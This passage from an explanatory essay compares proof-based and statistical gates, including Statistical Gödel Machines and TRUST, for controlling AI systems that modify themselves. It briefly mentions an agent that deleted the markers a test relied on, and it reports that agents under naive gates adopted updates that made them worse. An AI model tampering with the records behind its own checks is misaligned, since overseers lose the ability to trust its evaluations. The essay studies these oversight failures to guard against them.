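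For transformers, Scrivens derives a formula meant to replace the estimates. The full derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the constants of all later layers, because these can amplify a change. The version meant for use omits those factors. In a 28-layer model, if every later layer could double a change, the omitted factor for the first layer would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Even without these factors, the formula allows only 2.3 training steps at this model size.

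A smaller test used GPT-2 with 147,456 trainable parameters and defined a change as safe if the model's text-prediction error stayed within a set limit. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe. Of the 100 tested outside it, 92 were also safe, but the gate would have refused them.

Other researchers could check much of this, because Scrivens lists the scripts and random seeds and estimates that all the experiments take two to three hours on one graphics processor.

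### Gates that demand more evidence over time

A statistical gate can avoid the bound on classifiers by collecting more evidence as the number of decisions grows. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep the Gödel machine's rule that a system changes itself only when a benefit has been demonstrated, but they accept a statistical test instead of a proof. The system first fixes a candidate, then compares it with the current version on fresh data. The probability that test k accepts a candidate that is no better is at most αₖ, and the αₖ add up to no more than a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. The probability of ever accepting such a candidate therefore does not exceed that limit.

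The required evidence grows slowly. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and a candidate is better by 0.05 on average. For a test that accepts such a candidate with at least 90 per cent probability, Wu and colleagues give the sufficient sample size

(2/0.05²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(10))²

With αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the first test needs about 9,500 comparisons and the millionth about 39,800. The false acceptance rates have a finite sum, and the gate keeps accepting at least 90 per cent of improvements of this size. Replacing "safe" with "better by at least 0.05" therefore satisfies both of Scrivens's conditions without a proof about any candidate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a limit on how well the gate's information separates good proposals from bad ones, because here that information grows as the number of comparisons per test increases.

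Systems that modify themselves need some control of this kind. In one simulated task, Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds each and accepted every candidate that looked better on eight quick comparisons. In 76.5 per cent of the sequences, the system adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

Limiting the probability of even one mistake makes a gate cautious. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. They tested their gate, TRUST, on language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflows. When a gate accepted every update that scored higher on a fixed set of validation tasks, an average of 45.59 per cent of the accepted updates made the agent worse. With TRUST, the average was 2.78 per cent, and the agents also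 ended with higher scores than under the other statistical gates.

Reusing the same validation tasks is part of the problem, because later candidates can overfit to chance features of those tasks. TRUST requires stronger evidence when tasks are reused, but its guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough, which Gao and colleagues have to assume.

A limit on the share of bad updates works better for ordinary errors than for disasters. At 2.78 per cent, 1,000 accepted updates would include about 28 that make the system worse. TRUST can also tolerate a small loss in each update. If the tolerance is 1 percentage point, 20 updates could lower the score by almost 20 points without any of them counting as unacceptable. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier research on updating medical prediction models studied this gradual decline under the name "bio-creep".

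All these tests concern average scores. By the earlier sample-size formula, it would still take millions of runs without a failure to support the claim that a candidate fails at most once in a million runs, and every new candidate would need its own runs. A proof can rule out such failures within its model of the system, and a sound verifier is as reliable on the millionth candidate as on the first.

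That advantage depends on the verifier and the model being correct. If a proof gate accepted one unsafe proposal in 10,000, the sum of its error rates would be infinite, and it would fail Scrivens's first condition as a fixed classifier does. In practice, the errors would probably not be spread evenly, because a correct verifier makes none, while one with a bug may accept the same kind of unsafe network every time.

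Both approaches also need a part of the system that the rest can't change. Wu and colleagues put the test, its data and the record of past decisions in a protected layer, and require a separate justification for any change to it. The agent that deleted its markers shows that this layer must also include the records the test relies on. A Gödel machine has no such layer. It can replace its own proof searcher once it has used the old searcher and axioms to prove that the replacement is useful. If an axiom is false, a formally correct proof could lead it to install a worse searcher.
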